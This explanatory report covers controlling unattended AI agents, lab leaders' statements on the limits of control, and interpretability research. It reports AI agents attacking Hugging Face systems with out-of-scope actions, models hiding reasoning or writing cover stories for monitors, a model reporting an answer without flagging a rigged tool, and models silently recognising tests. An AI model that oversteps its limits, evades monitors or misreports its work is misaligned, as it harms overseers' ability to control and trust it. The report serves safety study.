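# Controlling AI agents that run for long periods without human supervision

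## What is an unattended AI agent, and how does it differ from a chatbot?

An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor. It runs in a loop, in which it acts, receives the result and chooses its next action. A chatbot built on the same model produces text that has no effect until a person reads it, whereas an agent's text includes commands that other software carries out. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and repair programs. Other agents search the scientific literature, answer customers or operate laboratory equipment.

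Many agents now work for hours at a time. Someone sets a task, leaves, and comes back to finished work. An unattended run is a period when an agent works without anyone reviewing its individual actions. Controlling such a run means keeping the agent's behaviour within the range the people responsible want, including behaviour nobody sees. Part of the difficulty comes from how developers make the model.

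### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each represented by a number. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

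The model that produces those probabilities is a neural network, made of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections, called weights, are learned in training, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the network on a huge amount of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error to make later predictions slightly better. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

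The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into a usable product. Developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different responses and an algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

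Developers also train many models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This improves results on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. It also lets anyone supervising an agent read what the agent is about to do, though this account may not be fully reliable.

Developers can't fix a fault in a model by finding the line of code that causes it, as they might in ordinary software. Instead, they can change the training data, the rewards or the written instructions, and then test the result. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a small experiment in which an agent learned something other than what was intended. Researchers trained it to collect a coin that sat in the same place in every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Collecting the coin and going to that place had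 earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward didn't distinguish between them.

### The agent loop

The software that turns a model into an agent is called a harness. It supplies the tools, passes text back and forth, and determines when a run ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness does this, and other harnesses work in much the same way.

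Suppose the program that compiles a company's sales figures every night has begun to crash. At six in the evening, an engineer tells an agent to find the cause, fix it, leave the customer database alone and write a report, and then goes home.

1. The harness assembles a prompt. Besides the engineer's request it contains standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of what the agent may do, and some facts about the computer.
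2. The model produces a chain of thought and then a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format. Here it asks to run the crashing program.
3. The harness runs the program and adds the output to the text so far. The output is an error message about a date.
4. The harness sends the whole text, now longer, back to the model. The model's next tool call opens the file that the error message named.
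5. The cycle repeats for hours. The agent edits the file, runs the program again, meets a different crash and searches for where the bad dates come from. Along the way it writes notes to a separate file on what it has tried and what remains.
6. When the text grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and the run goes on.
7. At some point the model produces a message with no tool call in it. The harness treats this as the end of the run, and the engineer finds the message in the morning as the final report.

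In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, an agent repairs some failing tests in four turns. It runs the tests, reads two files, makes an edit and tests again, then reports success. Longer runs can involve hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin. Without a cap on turns or spending, the loop continues until the model stops calling tools, and a vague request such as "improve this codebase" can keep it going for a long time.

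Bolin also points out that a coding agent's main output is usually the set of changes it has made on the machine. The closing message is the model's description of that work, so an engineer who reads only the message hasn't seen the changes themselves.

The model can act on the computer only through the harness, so the harness is a natural place to put limits. It can ask a person for permission or block a command outright. Blocking an action does not end the run. In Anthropic's harness, the model receives the refusal as a tool result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Engineers can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its actions can reach. A sandbox may not cover every tool the agent uses. The one in Codex applies only to commands that go through Codex's own command-line tool, and tools that users connect from elsewhere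 have to enforce their own limits. The programmer Simon Willison points out that, outside any sandbox, an agent with a command line can do anything its user could do there.

For this reason, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the model as only one part of what people need to assess, alongside the harness, the environment in which the agent acts, and the person or institution that gives it authority. A weak model with passwords to many systems can do more damage than a strong one that can only read files. A better harness also lets the same model complete measurably longer tasks, according to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks.

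### What the agent can take into account

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can use in one call, input and output combined. The model keeps no memory between calls, so Codex resends the entire history each time. Anything missing from that history doesn't affect the next action unless the agent looks it up.

Osmani's *Long-running Agents* notes that even a million-token context window fills up, and that a 24-hour run will not fit into any window the industry has planned. Recall also declines before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that in all models, the more tokens the window holds, the less accurately the model recalls any particular one.

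The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. In Claude Code, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops repetitive tool output. The agent then continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that an overly aggressive summary can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later, and according to the company's documentation, specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. The engineer's six o'clock order to leave the customer database alone is one such instruction, and by two in the morning the agent may still be following it only if a summary repeated it. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness includes in every request, which works if the person setting the task knows to do it.

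Compaction can also make a run harder to follow from outside. Codex's current method returns a shortened record that includes an encrypted item, so a user cannot read everything the agent carries forward.

Notes avoid some of these losses because the agent stores them outside the window and can reread them later. In an example from Anthropic, a Claude model playing a *Pokémon* video game kept running tallies over thousands of steps and used its notes to resume its plans after each reset. People can read these notes too, but they contain only what the model wrote down.

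Another way to save space is to divide the work. The main agent gives part of the job to a sub-agent, a second agent with an empty context window, which may use tens of thousands of tokens and return only a summary of one or two thousand. A person who follows only the main agent's record sees the same summary, so an error in it looks like any other finding to both of them.

A larger context window would help with some of this, but Chen and colleagues warn against treating it as a complete solution. The number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can take in at once and whether information persists between sessions are independent of one another, so an agent with a huge window can still start each session with no information from earlier ones.

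### Where the person stands

Engineers were grading how work is divided between people and machines long before language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must ask before each step has less autonomy than a crude one that runs in the background unchecked.

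For control, what matters most is when a person sees an action relative to its effects. Four positions cover the range.

| Position | What the person sees | Time to react | What the person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The proposed action, before it runs | As long as needed, because the agent waits | Any action the person recognises as wrong |
| Watching, able to interrupt | Actions as they happen | Often seconds | Later actions, seldom the current one |
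| Reviewing the result | The changes, the report and any log | As long as needed, but the run is over | Further use of the result |
| Absent | Nothing | None | Nothing |

Having an engineer approve every action takes a lot of time, though it looks like the safest option. If the overnight job makes 300 tool calls and the engineer spends thirty seconds on each, she will spend two and a half hours reading commands, most of them harmless. Feng and colleagues worry that a disengaged user will approve actions without checking them. They use the name "approver" only for someone whom the agent consults when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. This is less work than checking every action, but it depends on the agent flagging the right ones.

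Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news item on Anthropic's study of millions of interactions, reports that experienced users let the agent work for extended periods instead of approving each step, but interrupt it more often during complex tasks. This shift from approving to watching may well be sensible, but it assumes that somebody is watching. Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, describes running five to ten agents at once, delegating some tasks fully and watching others more closely. A person running ten agents watches one or two at a time and leaves the rest unattended. Zhu and Cai therefore caution against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

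Reviewing an agent's work afterward is effective when nothing takes effect until someone accepts it, as with a proposed change to a program. The engineer in the example is away all night and reviews the work at nine in the morning. If the repaired program emails its figures to clients at four, even a careful review comes five hours too late to stop that email.

### What changes when nobody is there

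Suppose the agent misreads the first error message and blames the date format, when in fact a supplier has begun sending damaged records. An engineer at the next desk might have noticed within a minute. With nobody there, the agent records the wrong diagnosis in its notes, repeats it in the summary, and bases the next six hours of work on it. Feng and colleagues point out that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes.

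They also say that intervention can introduce mistakes the agent would have avoided alone when the material is too complex for the user to follow, and that an agent in a closed environment may do little harm by running freely. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that AI systems have generally become more reliable, though they still commonly make mistakes on complex tasks. Leaving an agent alone therefore does not always make the work worse, but it always removes the chance to stop a bad action in time.

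That chance matters because many actions have lasting effects. A reader can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but a deleted file or a completed payment has to be reversed, if anyone can reverse it. The length of a run is a poor guide to the stakes. Zhu and Cai observe that one short command to an outside service may affect a live bank or hospital, while an elaborate virtual world may run in a simulator that researchers can reset. They also note that time horizon, the standard measure of how long a task an agent can complete, is based on the time a skilled person would need for the task, not on how long the agent can safely be left alone.

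An unattended agent can also meet situations that its instructions don't cover. Suppose the disk fills up at three in the morning. The agent has permission to delete files, and the largest ones are old backups. The engineer said nothing about backups because nobody was thinking about disks at six o'clock. A human colleague would probably phone the engineer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* concedes that less oversight leaves more room for an agent to misread what its user wants. Designers can instruct an agent to ask before any consequential action, but it is hard to recognise which actions are consequential, and an engineer who is asleep won't answer until morning. Until then, the agent either stops, which wastes the night, or does whatever its training and remaining instructions make likely.

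A model's behavior in chatbot tests is an uncertain guide to what it will do as an agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying models running as chatbots.

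## Why do leaders of AI labs say they cannot fully control their models?

Several leaders of AI labs have said publicly that they are uncertain about their own models. News reports tend to merge their remarks into a single admission that nobody can fully control AI because nobody fully understands it. Most of the individual statements are narrower, and journalists wrote some of the most quotable wording.

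### What the leaders said

Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (*MIT Technology Review*, 20 March 2026) draws on an interview with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI wants to build an agent-based system that can take on large research problems by itself. Heaven warns that language models are "not understood well enough for us to control them fully", but does not quote Pachocki as saying this.

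Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closer to saying it in December, in another interview with the magazine, though he was warning about systems that don't exist yet. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls for a 'Stopping Point' on AI*, quotes his fear that unchecked development could lead to systems generally smarter than people "and that people cannot really control".

The plainest statement about models already in use is older. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He was writing about mechanisms. For example, nobody can explain precisely why a language model summarising a financial document chooses one word over another. Amodei wrote that this also affects control, and that businesses avoid AI in some high-stakes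 work because "we can't fully set the limits on their behavior", which is the leaders' statement closest to Heaven's.

Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) also starts with the mechanisms inside models. Pachocki wrote that AI is "grown more than designed", and that although researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, as neuroscientists can in a brain, nobody can fully describe how the whole works. But much of the essay is about monitoring. OpenAI's main bet has been to read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. In training, the company rewards the result of the reasoning and tries not to grade the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its reasoning.

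Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", and gave three causes. Agents now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, much of which trainers do have to supervise. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing out any reasoning. Pachocki thinks researchers may overcome these problems, but expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far monitoring can be trusted. The essay commits OpenAI to holding back further scaling (training models with ever more computing power) when safety requires it.

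Five days earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, had described a similar difficulty: "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". Alignment auditors search a model for aims or habits that its developers did not want. Hubinger thought they would need new techniques to keep up, perhaps ones for looking inside the network.

Difficulty monitoring a model is a separate problem from not understanding how it works. A developer who has little idea how a network arrives at a plan can still read the plan and stop it. Less readable reasoning makes this harder, so it worries even people who never understood the mechanisms.

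On 1 September, announcing the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that AI was getting extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". In the same week he said "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Both remarks are about what capable AI will do to the world. The first doesn't mention control, but VandeHei and Allen (2026) quoted it in *Behind the Curtain* to support their own claim that the field's best minds "admit they can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it".

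Later that month, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, if left unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Hubinger also wrote in September that development was becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". Their concern that safety work might not keep up implies that they think developers have some control now.

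*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, reports the views of more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that recent advances had made unreleased models difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the monitors. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources may know more than anyone outside the companies, but they are anonymous, and the article gives no test results showing how often or how badly control failed.

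### The argument behind the statements

Most of these remarks rest on one line of reasoning, which Pachocki's essay comes closest to setting out in full. It has five steps.

1. Developers grow a model instead of designing it, through the repeated small adjustments of training. This is a fact about how the technology works.
2. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalization, which is how behaviour learned in training carries over to situations that training did not contain. This is a fact about the present state of the science. Pachocki adds a forecast, that researchers are unlikely to find such a theory soon without help from more powerful AI.
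3. Developers therefore cannot reliably predict what a model will do in a new situation. This is an inference.
4. Tests cannot cover every situation. This is a fact, since even a short request has more possible variants than anyone could run. That the untested situations will hold serious surprises is a further inference.
5. Developers must therefore watch for bad behaviour while the model works, and restrict what its actions can reach. This is a practical conclusion, and it assumes that watching and restricting are feasible.

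The argument depends most on its third step. The coin-collecting agent described earlier is a small example, because its behavior in training did not show what it would do once the coin moved. Pachocki gives a larger example from July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents respected one limit from their training and did not try to manipulate people into helping them. But they ignored others, taking actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of values OpenAI had taught them in other settings. OpenAI had not known in advance which parts of the training would carry over.

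Even without a theory of model behaviour, developers can often say what a model will usually do, though they can't promise what it will do every time. Pachocki says that rewarding aligned behaviour can be "very effective in the average case" but is brittle in situations the training didn't cover.

That difference is large for an unattended agent. Suppose an agent makes 300 tool calls a night, and one call in 10,000 is seriously wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one serious error is about 3 per cent in a single night and about 59 per cent over 30 nights. The agent would look almost perfectly reliable in a test of a few hundred calls.

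The fourth step becomes harder to avoid as models improve. Pachocki notes that as AI overtakes people in more respects, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable it is, so testers may not know what to test for. A model may also behave differently when it believes people are supervising it. Pachocki therefore insists that future AIs must hold to human values whether or not they think anyone is watching.

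The conclusion then depends on monitoring, which Pachocki and Hubinger say is getting worse. Pachocki writes that without a theory, the ability to check alignment by experiment is "arguably even more important than the alignment techniques themselves". If monitoring keeps weakening, half of the fifth step no longer works, and developers must rely more on restrictions or hold back stronger models.

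### Do the speakers' interests discredit the argument?

Lab leaders have several motives for saying they cannot fully control their models. A warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control also advertises its power. Safety rules may cost small rivals more than large companies, and critics call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists the objections that followed. Critics called the request regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naive about China, and found it odd that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the labs could in theory stop themselves.

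Some of these interests appear in the leaders' own writing. Pachocki's strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that the world needs them to defend against other dangerous AI, a defence that OpenAI intends to supply. Kahn (2026) calls this reasoning circular in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would apply interpretability commercially to create "a unique advantage", and wrote in 2026 that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

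Pachocki also says in his essay that no lab can responsibly keep scaling at top speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* remarks that this "reads oddly" from the head of research at the company releasing products fastest. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026), Pachocki's reason in the December interview for not simply stopping was that any company that slows down alone risks handing control of the technology's future to whoever does not. That may well be right, but it also suits the interests of a company in the lead.

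But the leaders have at least as strong a motive to reassure people. Amodei's 2025 essay says that opacity keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work, and that it is a legal barrier in mortgage lending because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. Saying that nobody can fully set the limits on a model's behaviour makes it harder to sell to those customers. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize", worth trillions of dollars a year, that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. With that much money at stake, leaders have as much reason to sound confident as to sound alarmed. The same suspicion should therefore apply to the good news in these texts, such as Pachocki's statement that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the model before it.

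The companies have also made sacrifices in line with some of their warnings. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training after the Hugging Face attack, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to strengthen security. In November OpenAI published its internal measurements of how well its models predict text, although Pachocki (2026) conceded in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. A company interested only in publicity could have got it without delaying its work or helping competitors. However, these accounts come from the companies themselves, and OpenAI might have had several reasons to slow training after an embarrassing attack.

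People with different interests make similar claims. Mills's sources fear that executives will choose profit over safety, so they are unlikely to be repeating company marketing. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) had already reported in October that elite researchers were openly challenging their companies. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also told VandeHei and Allen that developers are "sort of growing" their models.

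The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, goes further. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* says that outsiders have been able to talk every model so far into behaviour its developers meant to prevent, often within hours of release. It also describes how xAI, Elon Musk's company, had to instruct its chatbot Grok not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said about controversial topics. xAI was correcting behaviour that the public had already seen, which is roughly what we would expect from the argument if nobody had designed that behaviour. MIRI is not neutral, since it campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, but it has no model to sell and gains nothing from making Anthropic's products sound impressive.

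A speaker's motives matter only when the listener has to take the speaker's word, and the first two steps of the argument do not require that. The training methods are public, and anyone with a good theory of generalization could refute the second step by publishing it. The coin experiment did not need cooperation from a large lab.

Claims about unreleased models and internal monitoring are harder for outsiders to check because the companies hold the evidence. Axios relayed a report by the news site The Information that a new technique in OpenAI's latest model, Astra, may have made its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputes this. It says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was unintended. Outsiders have little means of settling the dispute. The objection is strong here, and it is a good reason to want independent evaluators inside the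 companies, as Amodei now proposes.

### Known architecture and unpredictable behaviour

Developers know the architecture and training procedure of their models completely. They can read every weight in the network and repeat every multiplication it performs. Some people find it absurd to claim that developers don't understand these systems, since engineers know how to build them. The venture capital firm SignalFire treats the claim as an industry "narrative" in its post *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026).

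Amodei compares developing a model to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant will grow, but cannot predict its exact shape or easily explain it afterwards. A developer likewise chooses the architecture, the kind of data and the learning algorithm, and the model's internal mechanisms emerge from those choices. Pachocki makes a similar point about large training runs, which OpenAI treats as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. A developer can therefore know exactly how a model was trained and still be unable to predict well what it will do in a particular situation, such as when a disk fills up overnight. Headlines that call models unknowable overstate the problem, however, because researchers have worked out some of what goes on inside them.

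It is harder to argue that unpredictable models are therefore uncontrollable. Amodei's essay mentions economies among the systems that people understand, and sometimes control, in principle but not in detail. The engineer with the failing sales program can't predict which files the agent will open tonight, but she can make it much harder for the agent to damage the customer database by not giving it the password. The five-step argument is consistent with this, since it ends with a recommendation for restrictions. It shows that developers cannot rely on training alone, not that nothing can restrain a model.

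Restrictions have limits too. An agent needs some access to do its job, and how it uses that access still depends on how its training generalizes. For example, an agent allowed to rewrite the sales program can rewrite it wrongly. Restrictions must also hold if the agent tries to get past them, and Pachocki describes current models as "becoming superhuman in their ability to break in and out of computer systems".

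Safeguards that contain this year's agent may not contain a much stronger one. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who recently joined its board, expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations. He is more pessimistic about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and personally thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping it under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

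## How much is known about how large language models work?

Developers can inspect every calculation in a language model, but they often cannot explain its answers or predict its behaviour. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. So far they can explain some outputs well, but they cannot explain many others at all.

### What developers know completely

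A large language model turns each token into a long list of numbers called an activation. The activation passes through the network's layers, which contain two main kinds of component. Attention moves information between tokens, so the activation for "it" can include information from an earlier noun. Multi-layer perceptrons, which consist of many simple units called neurons, process each token's activation separately. Each layer adds its results to the activation, and after the last layer a final calculation turns the activation into probabilities for the next token.

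*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so understanding them should be much easier than understanding living things. Researchers do have advantages that biologists lack. They can pause a model at any layer, copy all its activations, change one and rerun the remaining layers. But nobody designed the weights, and training rewards good predictions regardless of how tidily the weights are arranged.

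Most neurons in a large language model don't stand for a single idea. One neuron might respond to legal language, certain dates and recipes. A likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. They do this by using many neurons for each concept and reusing those neurons for other concepts. As a result, researchers can learn little about what a model is doing from a list of its active neurons.

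### How researchers look inside a model

The simplest tool is a probe, which tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. To test whether a model represents that a statement is false, a researcher runs thousands of true and false statements through it, records the activations and fits a formula that separates the two groups. In a linear probe, the formula is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, compared with a threshold. If the formula also sorts new statements correctly, the activations probably contain the information. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may be detecting something else that tends to accompany falsehood in the examples. Probes also can't reveal information that researchers didn't think to test for.

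A sparse autoencoder can turn up things nobody thought to look for. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed starting point, each d is a pattern in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that pattern in this activation. Training pushes the sum to match the original activation while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers call the patterns features. To label a feature, they collect the passages where it is most active and look for what those passages have in common.

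Features show what is active at one point, but not how it leads to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced those connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes in full, produces an attribution graph:

1. The researchers train a replacement for the model's multi-layer perceptrons, made of 30 million features that people can mostly interpret.
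2. They run one prompt through it, copying the attention patterns from the original model. Wherever the replacement's result differs from the original's, they add an error term to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret the error terms, but they show how much the explanation leaves out.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token.
4. They delete the features and connections that contribute little, and group similar features under one label.
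5. They go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In the last step, the researchers change features inside the model and observe how its output changes. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model outputs "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin", alongside a shortcut to the same output. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model produced other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, it produced "Sacramento".

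This is better evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the features affect the answer. It is still not conclusive, because some of the measured effects on other features would agree with the graph even if the graph were wrong. The researchers therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, the graph showed two calculations running in parallel. In the approximate one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, which dealt only with the last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

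The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph for this longer conversation showed the same two calculations as before and no carrying.

The model's explanation was wrong, but it was not necessarily a lie. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to add and learns to explain addition separately. Training changed how it adds in whatever ways improved its answers, while its explanation resembles the explanations of arithmetic in its training text. Nothing in the training ensures that the explanation matches the method. An engineer who reads an agent's report on why it changed a date format has the same problem, because the report may be sensible and still not describe what caused the change.

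A chain of thought written before the answer can be a better guide to how the model reached that answer, because the model's later tokens can depend on what it has already written. But it can also misrepresent how the model reached the answer. In another of the team's cases, the model worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it.

The addition case also shows that a model can reuse one mechanism in contexts where few people would expect it. The feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to supply the publication year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the feature helped it arrive at 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998.

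Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did. The work is also slow. A trained person can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes, but usually needs an hour or two to understand the overall picture, and checking it takes longer. Each graph starts from one output token, and an agent working overnight may produce 100,000 tokens.

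### Putting internal activity into words

A simpler approach is to train a language model to describe activations in ordinary English. Researchers had done this by 2024, but only for narrow tasks. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model, called oracles, to answer a much wider range of questions about the original's activations. A researcher writes a question containing placeholder tokens, and software adds the recorded activations at those positions, scaled to a suitable size. The oracles were trained on about a million examples of tasks such as guessing the words around an activation or saying whether a film review was positive.

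The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, models followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method. However, a simpler method that didn't look inside the model did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

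An oracle can also give a fluent answer that says little. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for specific concepts in fine-tuned oracles, and warns that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle fails to put into words. An oracle's failure to mention deception is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

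One difficulty is that nobody has a list of correct answers for what an activation means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without one. They used two copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards texts that allow an accurate rebuild. The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

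1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the rebuilt activation is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means a perfect rebuild. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so a substantial part of each activation was missing from the text. The score also doesn't measure whether individual sentences are true. The explanations often included false details, such as a quotation that appeared nowhere in the input. General themes were more reliable than specifics, and statements were more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring tokens.

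The researchers edited the explanations to test whether they were related to the model's behaviour. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the explanation indicated that it was preparing to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. This steering succeeded about half the time, sometimes with odd wording. It should hardly have worked at all if the explanations had been guesswork.

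They have also helped diagnose real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the team to suspect bad training data. The team then found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

In a case closer to an agent's work, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so a person relying on its report would not have known that the tool was broken. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this.

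The method can pick up suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised a test in 16 per cent of cases on an evaluation of destructive coding actions, although it never said so. The figure was 26 per cent on a well-known programming benchmark and below 1 per cent in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't check these figures directly, because nobody can observe what the model registered. But the signs did become rarer when they made the tests more realistic, as one would expect. They advise using the figures to compare tests, not as true rates.

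The most direct measurement comes from an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a model to have a hidden motive, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes. An AI agent then had to find the motive. It succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new explanations and no access to the training data, and less than 3 per cent of the time with other interpretability tools.

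Generating the explanations also takes a lot of compute. The system writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so nobody can run it over an entire long transcript. Probes need much less compute, which makes them better suited to monitoring agents live.

### Full reverse-engineering or useful tools?

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete explanation of how a network works. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Instead, it would choose specific safety problems and measure whether its methods helped to solve them. The company remained active in the field, and in the same month it released what Axios calls the largest open set of interpretability tools so far.

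The team thinks the strongest argument for the change is that the new approach seems likely to have an impact on safety. More capable models also show more of the worrying behaviour that researchers want to study. Another reason was disappointment with the field's progress, including the team's own. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries left significant errors that showed no sign of going away. The team had hoped that probes built on the dictionaries' features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Interventions were also hard to interpret, because when a researcher disables one component of a network, others may take over its work, making it look less important than it was. Agents are also harder to study than chatbots, since their behaviour depends on long reasoning and many tool calls. The team still considers sparse autoencoders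 useful for making unexpected discoveries.

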